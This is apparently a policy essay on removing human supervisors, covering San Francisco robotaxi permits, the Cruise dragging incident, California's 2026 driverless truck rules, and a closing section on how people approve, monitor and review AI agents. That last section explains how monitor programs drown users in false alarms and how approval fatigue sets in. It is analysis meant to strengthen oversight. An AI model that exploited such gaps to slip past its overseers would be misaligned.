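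## Robotaxis without safety drivers in San Francisco, 2018 to 2026

The developers of new reactors could argue that their plants stay safe if the operators do nothing, but a car that stops in the wrong place can block a fire engine. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) nevertheless let two companies, Cruise and Waymo, charge for rides anywhere in San Francisco, at any hour, without a safety driver in the car. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost its driverless permits less than eleven weeks later, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The CPUC had approved Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, under the same criteria on the same day. By September 2025 Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California.

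### Two agencies, two permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an automated car may drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. The DMV has had rules for testing with a human driver since 2014. In April 2018 it added a permit for testing without a driver and another for commercial use, known as deployment, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). To test without a driver, a company had to define the roads and conditions its cars could handle, give the police a plan for dealing with the cars, and keep a communication link to a remote operator. For deployment, it had to certify that its cars could obey all the rules of the road.

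The permit process resembled staged approval, but no company had to complete a set number of miles at one stage before moving to the next. The DMV's crash-reporting rule applied only to cars under a testing permit, so the DMV required less information once a car was in commercial service. Companies still submitted reports on deployed cars, which federal rules also required.

The CPUC's 2018 pilot programme allowed free rides, and its 2020 decision allowed companies to charge fares, in each case with or without a safety driver. To charge for driverless rides, a company had to get the DMV's deployment permit, operate on California roads for 30 days after receiving it, and have a passenger safety plan. The plan had to explain, for example, how riders could reach the company during a trip and what the company would do about a hostile person near the car.

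By the summer of 2023, Cruise and Waymo were both running cars without drivers in San Francisco. CPUC (2023) set out what each company was allowed to do there.

| Service in San Francisco | Cruise before the vote | Waymo before the vote | Both after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver, paid rides | Whole city, any time | Whole city, any time | Whole city, any time |
| No safety driver, free rides | Whole city, any time | Whole city, any time | Whole city, any time |
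| No safety driver, paid rides | Parts of the city, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Not allowed | Whole city, any time |

A Cruise vice president told the commissioners that they were voting on fares, not on the number of cars. This was formally correct, because the DMV had already approved the cars for the whole city, but fares help to pay for a larger fleet. Mission Local (2023) reported that Cruise had permission for 303 cars in San Francisco and Waymo had 250, and that Cruise's chief executive had told investors the city could handle several thousand Cruise cars.

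### The city's case for going slowly

After Waymo and Cruise applied to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) in December 2022, San Francisco's transport agencies asked the commission to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleets grow only in fixed steps. They also asked for new measures of driverless performance, with the data open to the public for 30 days before any expansion.

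Their evidence was mostly about cars that stopped where they should not. 911 callers had reported 92 such stops between late May and December 2022, most involving Cruise. The city had logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds by June 2023, according to the City of San Francisco's *San Francisco’s Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (2023). The fire department had written 55 reports of driverless cars getting in its way. Some cars blocked a fire station or the route to an emergency, while others hit or nearly hit hoses and firefighters.

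The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, testified that a fire can double in size in a minute. Waymo said it took 10 minutes on average to retrieve a stuck car, and Cruise said 14. To move a car sooner, firefighters had to phone the company or talk to its remote staff through the car window, and most firefighters do not carry a phone at an emergency.

Cruise gave a very different account of the same streets at the CPUC's *Status Conference* (2023), a hearing three days before the vote. It said its cars had encountered emergency scenes 168,000 times since January and passed through 98 to 99% of them without help. It reported sending staff to retrieve stuck cars 177 times in almost 2.1 million driverless miles. Only two of these cases involved emergency workers, who got around the car both times.

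The companies and the fire department counted different events, so the companies' figures do not refute the department's. A car that drives over a hose and leaves, or blocks an engine for five minutes before moving off, never needs retrieval. The companies also defined "retrieval" themselves, because the CPUC had not.

### What the commission would consider

On 10 August the commissioners approved both requests by three votes to one. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), on Cruise, assesses whether the application was complete and the safety plan reasonable. The 2020 decision had set no threshold for past performance, so an application could not fail because of the number of blocked streets.

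CPUC staff ruled that San Francisco's objections were not a valid protest, because the agency's procedures do not allow a protest to reopen an earlier decision or rely purely on policy. They still answered the objections. The commission agreed that the stops were hazardous but would not limit hours, areas or fleet size, saying that the DMV had authority over whether the cars could drive safely. It called the city's reports "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change the result. The city could collect only anecdotes because nobody had required the companies to report these stops. In practice, the city bore the burden of proof even though the companies held most of the data.

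San Francisco had also calculated that both companies' cars were in more injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The commission rejected the calculation, with good reason. The Waymo figure seemed to be based on two crashes, both with a safety driver on board. In one, another car hit the Waymo from behind, and in the other, by Waymo's account, its car didn't touch anything. The city had also used only six months of data and compared downtown driving with a national average.

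But the same shortage of miles weakens the commission's finding that both companies had a "good safety record". The city's data covered about 790,000 miles for Cruise and 1.9 million for Waymo. At the national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.6 injuries over Cruise's distance and 1.5 over Waymo's. They would have a 54% chance of causing none over Cruise's distance and a 23% chance over Waymo's, so neither two injuries nor a clean record is strong evidence of how safe the cars were.

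Commissioner John Reynolds, who voted in favour, acknowledged that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers. EASA later treated a similar lack of data as a reason to keep two pilots in the cockpit. Genevieve Shiroma, who cast the only vote against, wanted to wait until 1 November so that the companies could explain how their cars would stay out of the way at emergencies.

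San Francisco went to court to challenge the permit that the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had given Waymo, and lost in 2025. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, a law firm's summary, reports that the court would overturn the commission's findings only if no reasonable person could have reached them. The court found it reasonable for the commission to rely on the DMV for road safety, because the DMV knew far more about the subject. The commission could therefore lawfully leave road safety to the DMV, but the ruling did not settle whether the DMV had checked enough.

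### Supporters and opponents

Supporters sent 38 letters for Waymo and 39 for Cruise during the first round of comments, while critics sent three about each company. Business groups and technology associations wrote many of the supportive letters. The American Council of the Blind and the United Spinal Association, which represent people who often cannot drive, also wrote in support. Cruise claimed, based on its own calculations, that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in comparable conditions, and 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury.

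Disabled people did not all agree. Some told the commission that no rule required wheelchair-accessible cars, and asked whether the software could recognise disabled pedestrians. The number of letters is also weak evidence of how broad the support was. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) records that a toy charity linked to the San Francisco firefighters' union wrote in support of Waymo. The union itself opposed the expansion.

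Unions were divided too. An electricians' local and a janitors' local, which had just signed agreements with Cruise covering "dozens of workers" at its charging sites, spoke in favour. Thirty labour organisations signed a statement by the California Labor Federation (2023) that asked for a delay until there was evidence of safety and a better estimate of the jobs at risk. These organisations had less leverage than the guards and drivers at Southern, who could stop the trains. Most of the jobs at risk belonged to taxi, bus and delivery drivers who did not work for Cruise or Waymo and so could not strike against those companies.

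Reynolds had been a lawyer at Cruise from 2019 to 2021. After leaving, he stayed out of votes on automated cars for the one year the law required, then voted on Cruise's request. The Teamsters, the truckers' union, later called on him to resign in *CPUC Backtracks on Cruise, but Robotaxis Remain on California Roads* (2023).

### The crash of 2 October 2023

A Cruise car collided with a fire truck within days of the vote. Hetzner (2023) reports that Nicholson had already complained that it was not her firefighters' job to "babysit" the cars. The DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

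At about 9:30 pm on 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped with the pedestrian underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph before it stopped again.

Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the video Cruise showed them ended at the car's first stop, and nobody from the company mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, which automatically ended the company's right to carry passengers in driverless cars under the CPUC's programme.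 Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

Cruise never got its driverless permits back. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024, and in February 2025 Cruise announced that the service would not return.

### Was the approval standard at fault?

The car could still have been on Market Street if the CPUC had refused Cruise's request in August. The crash happened half an hour before Cruise's old paid hours began, but the company could already run without a driver at any time if it did not charge. Shiroma's delay to 1 November would probably not have prevented the pedestrian's injuries either, though it would have spared the commission some embarrassment, because the suspension came a week before that date.

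The performance measures that San Francisco wanted might not have prevented the crash either. They mainly covered cars that stopped in traffic and stayed there, whereas this car did harm by trying to clear the lane. Pulling over after a stop is usually right but is disastrous if somebody is under the car, and a count of blocked streets would not have revealed that the software failed to distinguish the two situations. A safety case might have revealed this if it had required Cruise to work out what the car would do after each kind of collision and to test those predictions.

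The standard's clearer fault is that the commission could not use it to distinguish Cruise from Waymo. Most of the early complaints were about Cruise, but the city did not know whether Waymo was better or had just driven less, because the companies had kept their operating data confidential. Both submitted complete applications and reasonable plans, so both passed. The commission relied on the DMV to assess safety on the road, and the DMV relied partly on the manufacturer's own certification.

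### Would an honest report have been enough?

Cruise would probably have lost its driverless permits even if it had given an honest report. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds, including misrepresentation and a finding that the vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation", based on their performance. The order adds that a car that moves off with a person underneath it may be unable to respond safely to other incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise's driverless test cars might have the same fault.

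In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign after a rare rounding error shut down its driving software. Only three cars had the fault, and Pony.ai reported the crash and corrected the code at once. The California Department of Motor Vehicles still withdrew the company's permit, and when it restored the permit in late 2022, it required a safety driver.

If Cruise had told the DMV on 3 October that the car had dragged someone, the DMV could have taken the fleet off the road up to three weeks sooner. It might also have accepted a narrower remedy, as it had in August, if it could have trusted Cruise's account of the fault and the repair. A regulator that leaves most of the testing to the company depends on the company's reports, so the omission also cast doubt on Cruise's other evidence.

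### Who watches a driverless car

Both companies use remote assistance, in which staff outside the vehicle advise it without driving it continuously. Cruise told the commissioners that it tracked its cars around the clock. A remote adviser could see a car's exact position, the video from its outside cameras, a laser map of its surroundings and the objects its software had detected. If the car could not work out how to proceed, the adviser might confirm the right path, and the car then drove itself.

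Cruise cars automatically contacted remote assistance whenever they detected an emergency vehicle. If each of the 168,000 encounters set off an alert, advisers received about 840 alerts a day and had to step in for between 8 and 17 of them. Bainbridge warned about this kind of monitoring, in which people must stay alert but rarely need to act.

Cruise attributed about 17% of its 177 retrievals, or roughly 30, to remote advisers who had ordered a car to stop too early out of caution. Lost connections accounted for another 7%, or about 12. Most of the rest came from faulty doors, windows and tablets, or from members of the public who slashed tires or otherwise interfered with the cars.

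Remote assistance suits a car that has stopped and can wait. It could hardly have helped on 2 October. Covering 20 feet while accelerating to 7 mph takes about four seconds, and an adviser would have had only that long to notice the pedestrian, understand what the car was about to do and stop it. A safety driver would have had a better chance, having felt the impact and with a brake pedal to press.

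A company saves on labour only if each remote adviser serves many cars. European researchers found the same difficulty with pilots on the ground. People outside the company also do some of the supervising. A police officer who directs a robotaxi around a fire is supervising it for a few minutes, without training or pay from the operator. A 2024 California law tried to make this work easier by requiring a dedicated emergency telephone line and a way for emergency officials to have a car moved.

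### Waymo's record since the vote

Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, by the California State Assembly's count. Its later expansions have not needed a vote like the one in August 2023. CPUC (2024) explains that staff may approve such a request if this takes only a technical check that it falls within what the commission has already authorised. Waymo's request in CPUC (2026) covered more of Northern and Southern California and a new vehicle, the Ojai. The August 2023 decision therefore influenced far more driving than that done by the 250 cars Waymo then had in San Francisco.

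Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and his colleagues, published their comparison with human drivers too late for the vote. It covered 7.14 million driverless miles, and Waymo had driven only a little over 3 million when the vote took place. The comparison included only about three vehicles in injury crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.09 and 1.2 per million miles. The choice of human benchmark also matters because city streets differ from the national average, which is the reason the commission gave for rejecting San Francisco's calculation.

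Federal crash reports, which cover all automated vehicles in the country, listed 218 crashes with injuries and two deaths from 2021 to mid-2026. Of the injury crashes, 183 caused only minor injuries and seven caused serious ones. These counts do not show who was at fault. They also cannot be divided by Waymo's California miles to produce a crash rate, because they cover other companies, other states and a longer period.

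Deaths are too rare to settle yet whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.7 deaths over the 61.5 million miles Waymo has driven. Waymo has kept its permit while operating at a much larger scale than Cruise ever did, which is encouraging but does not prove that its cars are safer.

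### The power cut of December 2025

In December 2025 a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. The cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot. Waymo has since updated the software to handle dark signals better.

Crash rates per mile do not capture this kind of failure. Some human drivers handle a dark junction badly, but they don't all make the same mistake. Waymo's cars run similar software, so a situation that stops one may stop many at once. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars is stuck for one hour in every 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one car is stuck at any time, and a small retrieval team can cope. If all the cars instead get stuck at once, for one hour about every six weeks, the average is the same, but the streets are blocked and no retrieval team is large enough.

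A remote adviser who can easily serve 20 cars on an ordinary day cannot help all 20 when a power cut stops them together, which is also when the fire department most needs clear streets. A regulator would want to know how many cars the remote staff can help at once, as well as how often one car needs help.

The DMV learned of such stalls only from news reports and social media until its April 2026 rules required companies to report them, including whether several of their cars had stopped at once. Peter Finn of the Teamsters, a union suing the DMV over driverless trucks, cited the blackout in an interview and claimed that "any time anything goes wrong at all, the system completely fails" (Los Angeles Times, *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says*). He exaggerated, since the cars did complete their trips, but a human driver can usually get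 through a junction when its signals are out.

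## Driverless heavy trucks in California, 2023 to 2026

In April 2026, the California DMV lifted the state's ban on automated heavy trucks. Until then it had refused permits for automated vehicles with a loaded weight rating of 10,001 lb or more, which range from larger delivery vans to full-size tractor-trailers. Under the new rules, a company must complete a million miles of testing and submit a safety case before it can run trucks with nobody on board. The Teamsters, who had been trying since 2023 to keep a person in the cab, sued in August 2026 to have the rules set aside.

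### Two bills and two vetoes

In 2023 the Teamsters sponsored Assembly Bill 316, which would have required a human safety operator in heavy automated trucks for at least five years. Highway safety advocates backed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023) lists driverless-technology companies, Silicon Valley lobbyists and chambers of commerce among the opponents. The industry's trade association argued that the bill would "undermine oversight of expert regulators", but it passed without much opposition, according to NewsNation's *FAQ*.

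Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 316 on 22 September 2023. In his *AB 316 Veto Message* (2023), he called the bill unnecessary because a 2012 law already let the DMV regulate automated vehicles, and the DMV could suspend or revoke permits. He expected the DMV to publish draft rules "in the coming months". He also told the state's labour agency to recommend ways of limiting the effect on jobs. Fortune (2023) reported that Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, head of the California Labor Federation, called the veto shocking and estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state.

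The DMV took eleven months to publish the draft. By then Aguiar-Curry, the Assembly member behind the first bill, was promoting a nearly identical one. The Assembly passed it 70 to 1, according to Transport Topics' *California Gov. Newsom Again Vetoes Autonomous Truck Bill*. This bill also called for a report to the legislature on how the technology affected safety and employment, according to *2024* (2024) from CARB, the state's air regulator. Newsom vetoed it on 27 September 2024. In his *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024), he said that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy automated vehicles and that California was the only state still actively prohibiting them. He said he had offered several rounds of amendments, without success.

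In both messages, Newsom argued about who should decide. He preferred an agency that could judge each application to a legislature that would forbid them all, and he did not claim that trucks were safe without a driver. The 35 jurisdictions that permit testing are weak evidence of safety, because permission does not show how the tests went. But developers could take their trucks to those places, so the ban protected Californian roads and jobs without holding back the technology much.

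### What a company must do

The DMV adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026. They use staged approval, in which a company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to run a commercial service. Robotaxi companies must now meet a mileage minimum too, a tenth of the one for heavy trucks.

| Minimum test miles | Most vehicles up to 10,000 lb | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| With a safety driver | 50,000 | 500,000 |
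| Without a safety driver | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| To change a commercial permit | 25,000 | 250,000 |

Under the deployment rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a truck company may drive up to 400,000 miles of each of the two test stages in other states if it supplies the reports that California requires. It must drive at least 200,000 of the total million miles in California. The tests must cover the kinds of road and all the conditions in which the trucks are meant to operate.

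The last row of the table applies when a company wants to change the terms of a permit it already has. The law firm Covington counts seven changes that need new permission, ranging from a different level of automation to different days of operation. The company must also update its safety case. These requirements keep the burden of proof on the company as it expands, although 250,000 miles seems a lot to require for a change as small as adding Sunday operation.

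Heavy trucks may not carry hazardous materials that require a warning placard. They may use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only when these are on a direct route between places such as depots, warehouses and fuel stations. The 2024 draft would have confined them to roads with limits of 50 mph or more.

The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains other changes the industry won during the consultation. Companies no longer have to submit every route they plan to use, which they had called burdensome. They also no longer have to report every time the automation disengages, only failures that prevent it from driving reliably. The second change probably improves the evidence, because a company can make its disengagement figures look better by telling safety drivers to wait longer before they take over, which makes testing more dangerous.

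### The safety case and "unreasonable risk"

Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for testing, a company's safety case must show that the automated driving system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Covington counts 14 areas that the safety case must cover, including the system's design, testing, maintenance and incident investigation. The testing section may explain how the company looks for dangerous situations that nobody has yet identified, which a mileage total or a list of known hazards cannot cover.

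For driverless operation, the company must also describe its remote assistance, state the average and maximum delay on the link between the vehicle and remote staff, and show that the operation is robust despite those delays. At 65 mph a truck covers about 95 feet a second, so a remote adviser can rarely prevent a crash but can help a truck that has already stopped.

Federal regulators have invited manufacturers to publish safety assessments for nearly a decade but neither approve nor comment on them, and Covington describes the typical assessment as a high-level narrative. California makes the document compulsory, and the DMV will evaluate it, with outside experts if necessary. The DMV rejected some commenters' objection that the requirement goes beyond the industry's own definition of a safety case. The DMV's evaluation fills part of the gap in the 2023 robotaxi decision, when the agencies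 relied heavily on companies' own certification. The company must still certify that it is satisfied its vehicles are safe, but Covington reports that the DMV must now be satisfied too.

The rules do not define "unreasonable risk", so two officials could agree on every fact in a safety case and still disagree about the permit. A requirement for an equivalent level of safety would at least make the human driver the standard of comparison. Without one, the DMV could compare a driverless truck with the average trucker, whose record includes crashes by people who were drunk or asleep, or with a rested and sober professional, who is much harder to match. It also has to decide whether fewer ordinary crashes can make up for a new kind of crash that no human would cause. Fleet size matters too, because a fault that is tolerable in 20 trucks may not be tolerable in 20,000.

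The applicant bears the burden of proof, because the DMV will not issue a permit unless it is convinced. How much proof the DMV requires will depend on its first few decisions.

### What a million miles can show

Suppose that a company completes the full million miles without a fatal crash. By the formula used earlier for driverless cars, the true rate is probably below:

3 / 1,000,000 = 3 per million miles, or 300 per 100 million miles

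Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American roads as a whole. The test therefore rules out only trucks at least about 275 times as deadly as ordinary traffic. Trucks 100 times as deadly would still have about one chance in three of finishing without killing anyone.

Human-driven heavy trucks have their own fatality rate, but it hardly affects the conclusion. Even at five times the average rate for all traffic, human truckers would have a 95% chance of driving a million miles without a death. Good drivers would be expected to complete such a test without a death, but machines that are far worse would also be quite likely to.

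The evidence is weaker still for trucks with nobody on board, because a safety driver may have prevented crashes during the first half of the test. The 500,000 driverless miles alone give an upper limit of 6 fatal crashes per million miles. Injury counts add little evidence, because at the national rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause fewer than one injury in the whole million miles.

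The miles are much better evidence about common faults. If a truck gets stuck once every 10,000 miles, the driverless stage will produce about 50 such events, enough to estimate the true rate at between roughly one in 7,600 miles and one in 13,500. If no truck gets stuck at all, the true rate is probably below one in 167,000 miles. A company applying for a commercial permit must report the past year's immobilised vehicles, hard braking and collisions. San Francisco asked for this kind of information about robotaxis in 2023.

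Test miles also expose the trucks to situations that their designers may not have thought of, which the company can then add to its simulations. A mileage minimum therefore helps check that the system works in ordinary traffic and provides material for the safety case. No realistic minimum could show that driverless trucks kill fewer people than human drivers do. If 20 trucks each drove 500 miles a day, they would finish the driverless stage in 50 days, but they would need about 75 years to drive 275 million miles, the distance they would have to cover without a death to show that they are as safe as ordinary traffic.

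A large fleet would produce the evidence quickly. Aurora, the most advanced of the American developers in commercial service, plans to have 30,000 driverless trucks on American highways by 2030, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). At 500 miles a day each, they would cover 275 million miles in about 18 days. But by then any harm would also occur on that scale, so much depends on how fast the fleet grows and what the DMV can do when something goes wrong.

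### Restricting a permit after approval

The DMV may revoke a permit if it finds that the vehicles pose an unreasonable risk or an "imminent hazard". The rules define the second term as an operating condition that is substantially likely to cause or worsen a severe injury if the DMV waits for an investigation to finish. The California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that it can also impose narrower limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather. It had no such formal powers when it suspended Cruise in 2023.

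In November 2026 California barred Waymo's robotaxis from all its freeways as an imminent hazard, after the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reports that some drove into a closed section of US Route 101, and that in San Francisco one tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective action. Waymo also withdrew from freeways in its other markets while it reviewed its performance.

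This was a proportionate use of the new powers, because it removed the cars from the roads where the fault was dangerous and let the service continue elsewhere. The fault also shows how little a mileage minimum can guarantee. By the California State Assembly's count, Waymo drove more than 60 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025. This is many times what the rules require of a truck company, although the total includes city streets as well as freeways.

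The same freeway ban would in effect close a long-distance trucking business, because its trucks depend on freeways, while Waymo could keep giving half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. The DMV might therefore hesitate longer before imposing a ban on a truck company. Limits on speed, weather or particular stretches of road would be easier to use, provided that the fault appears only in certain conditions.

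### Trucks in Texas

Many Californian developers have tested in Texas, where they faced no such ban. Aurora said in May 2025 that it was starting a commercial driverless service between Dallas and Houston, after briefing officials (Hayek, 2026, *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks*). It has since added routes from Fort Worth to El Paso and Phoenix, and from Laredo to Dallas. By October 2026 it had around 20 self-driving trucks on the road and was aiming for 200 driverless ones by the end of the year.

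The service shows that a truck can complete long commercial trips, some about 1,000 miles, without a driver. It is too small to show how safe such trucks are. Twenty trucks driving 500 miles a day would cover 3.65 million miles in a year. Ordinary traffic would be expected to cause about 0.04 deaths over that distance. OOIDA, an association of truckers who own their vehicles, maintains that automated trucks have not yet proved safe at scale (Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*). That is correct for a fleet of this size, but it does not mean that the trucks are dangerous.

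Aurora's experience in Texas also gives it an advantage in California. Recent testing in other states could count for up to 800,000 miles of its million-mile minimum, if Aurora supplies the required reports and the roads and conditions are comparable. For companies with a fleet elsewhere, the 200,000 miles in California may be the only part of the minimum that takes much extra time.

### The Teamsters' lawsuit

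Teamsters California, which represents about 250,000 workers in several industries, sued the DMV and the state's finance department in Alameda County on 5 August 2026. The union says that self-driving trucks endanger the public and threaten jobs, but its legal case is mainly about a detailed economic assessment that the DMV did not prepare. California law requires an agency to prepare one for any rule with an estimated cost or benefit of more than $50 million in one year. The DMV estimated that its new rules would cost $5.8 million.

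Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* reports that the union estimates first-year costs of almost $288 million in direct costs alone, or almost $576 million including indirect costs. The direct estimate is about 50 times the DMV's. It includes what truck companies would spend to enter California, such as spending on buildings, vehicles, test drivers and technicians, which the union says the DMV left out.

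The rules allow this spending but do not require it, and the court may have to decide whether it counts. An estimate that includes only the cost of complying with the rules will be small. It will also miss the main economic effect, which is what companies would spend in California, because the purpose of lifting the ban was to let them bring their trucks there. The Federal Railroad Administration similarly left the wages of second crew members out of the cost of its crew rule. It won in court partly because its statute did not require it to weigh costs, whereas the DMV is subject to a law that sets a dollar threshold.

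The $288 million figure may well be too high for the first year, since Kodiak, one of the first companies to get a permit, began testing with a handful of trucks. But the union's case does not depend on the full amount, because even a fifth of it would exceed the $50 million threshold.

The two sides are further apart on jobs. The DMV said the rules were unlikely to eliminate any, while the union said they could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 truck drivers. The Los Angeles Times puts the number of freight drivers in California at more than 130,000. Both figures are counts of people whose work might be at risk, not forecasts of job losses. The DMV's answer is reasonable for the first years of testing, when every truck has a safety driver, but hard to believe over the longer period for which companies are investing. Eyal Cohen, whose company Humble Robotics is building trucks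 with no driver's seat, said he did not expect self-driving trucks to replace human drivers soon.

The union also accuses the DMV of rushing the rules through without considering the public's views, but the record does not support this very well. The DMV held workshops in 2023, published a draft in August 2024 and took comments until mid-October. It made a formal proposal in April 2025, accepted comments for another 45 days and held a hearing in San Francisco on 10 June. It issued a revised text that December (California DMV, 2025) and another in January 2026, and adopted the rules three months later. William Riggs, who directs a research programme on automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, called the charge of haste "a bit of a revisionist history".

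The Teamsters have a better complaint about what the DMV studied, because a long consultation does not replace an economic study if the law required one. Manufacturers had requested many of the changes the DMV made during the consultation, and the DMV's list of groups at the hearing includes companies, consumer and privacy advocates and local transport agencies, but no unions. Anyone could comment in writing, though, so this does not show that the DMV shut the Teamsters out.

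The union has asked the court to set the rules aside until the DMV has completed the study and consulted the public again. A victory would delay the rules but would not guarantee a driver in every cab, because the DMV could later adopt the same rules with more supporting documentation. The delay might still help the union by giving a new governor and legislature an opportunity to intervene.

### The industry's reply

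Aurora and several other developers welcomed the rules for making the requirements clear, although the requirements are stricter than in most states that allow testing. Ariel Wolf, head of the automated-vehicle practice at the law firm Venable, said in FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* that after at least eight years of work by experts and interested parties, anyone who wants to overturn the rules should have to explain what is wrong with them. He did not expect a rush into the state, because entering it takes a large investment.

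Wolf is right that the burden of justifying a political change has moved from the industry to the union. Before April 2026 the industry needed a change in the rules, and now the union does. But a truck company must still convince the DMV that its own vehicles are safe.

Riggs adds that the union should compare the machines with real truck drivers, some of whom fall asleep, get distracted or drive while impaired. That is a fair standard, but the industry has not driven enough miles to show that its trucks meet it. He also expects automation to create work in fleet operations, maintenance and logistics. Some drivers could move into those jobs, but a technician's job at a depot may not suit someone who has spent 20 years on the road, and a company would save little on labour if it needed as many technicians as it once had drivers.

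### Washington and the next governor

A federal rule impeded driverless trucks even in states that allowed them. It requires the driver of a truck stopped at the roadside to place warning devices around it, which a truck with no driver cannot do. This is the kind of duty Bainbridge described, one left to people after the rest of a job is automated. Waymo and Aurora asked for an exemption in 2023 and did not get one under President Biden. Aurora sued in early 2025, and that October the Trump administration granted a three-month waiver, which it extended several times.

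In October 2026 the Department of Transportation approved a five-year exemption that lets companies use flashing beacons on the cab instead. A company must notify the federal truck safety agency before using the exemption and report any crash that happens while the beacons are on or should have been. Todd Spencer, the president of OOIDA, objected to relaxing safety standards for an industry that he said resists "even minimal transparency and accountability". The crash reports should help show whether beacons are an adequate substitute, as long as companies also report how often their trucks stop.

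The exemption does not override California's rules, which require companies to show the DMV any federal exemption they rely on. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in April 2025 that he wanted to move towards "a single national standard" for automated vehicles. Covington reports that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn or negate California's rules. It also thinks that some of the equipment the rules require, such as the light showing when the automation is on, may already conflict with federal authority over vehicle design. Congress could use a national standard either to remove California's mileage minimum or to require a human operator everywhere.

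The Teamsters have also taken their campaign to other states. In Nevada they supported a bill to require a trained operator in commercial vehicles above 26,000 lb. The bill passed the state senate in 2025 but failed in the assembly.

Californians elect Newsom's successor in November 2026. FreightWaves reported that several candidates for governor had criticised the DMV's rules, but said a quick reversal would be politically and procedurally difficult. That may underestimate the legislature, which passed a human-operator bill two years in a row, the second time with only one vote against in the Assembly, before Newsom vetoed it each time. A governor willing to sign such a bill could require safety drivers again much faster than the DMV could write new rules, whatever the court decides about the economic study.

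The DMV issued the first permits to Aurora and Kodiak in August 2026, days after the Teamsters sued (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Kodiak began testing mostly around its Mountain View office. Dnistran notes in *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California* that both companies must keep a safety driver behind the wheel for now. The suit was apparently still pending in late November, and no company appeared to have permission to run a heavy truck in California with an empty cab.

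## AI agents that act with less human approval: who decides, and which approval methods carry over

A company usually needs no one's permission to stop having a person approve its AI agent's actions, whereas a truck company in California needs a permit to run a truck with no one in the cab. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment system. It chooses an action, then uses the result to choose the next one, and some agents now run this way for days. Lawmakers in the European Union and Illinois have adopted rules on how companies must supervise powerful AI systems, but these rules mostly let the developer decide how much supervision is enough.

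### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

Under the strictest check, a person approves each action before the agent takes it, as a guard checks the doors before each departure. If an agent takes 600 actions in a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, the person spends five hours approving them. After 500 harmless actions, that person is unlikely to read the next request carefully. Many products therefore require approval only for sensitive actions, so software selects which actions the person sees.

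A person can also monitor the agent while it works and stop it if necessary, as a safety driver does. Nobody can watch closely for days, so a second program may monitor the agent and alert a person. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 runs contain a serious unwanted action, and that the second program catches 9 of them but raises a false alarm in 2% of the other runs. The user will get about 209 alerts for every 10,000 runs, and only 9 will be real. Someone who has dismissed 20 false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one.

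Reviewing an agent's work only after it has finished is not human oversight in the strict sense, because the reviewer can no longer stop the agent. Such review works well for a draft report or for code that nobody has installed yet, but it comes too late to prevent a wrong payment or the deletion of a file.

### Who may remove a check

Most office and software work has no minimum staffing rule. The developer decides which actions an agent may take without asking, and customers can often loosen or tighten these settings. The developer's position is similar to that of a British train operator that wants to run trains without guards, except that no regulator like the Office of Rail and Road inspects most agents at work.

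Senior committees at the large AI developers decide on the most serious risks. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, lists a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI that reports to the company's leadership and a board committee, and several safety councils at Google DeepMind. Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. These committees can be strict, but they belong to the company that wants to use the system.

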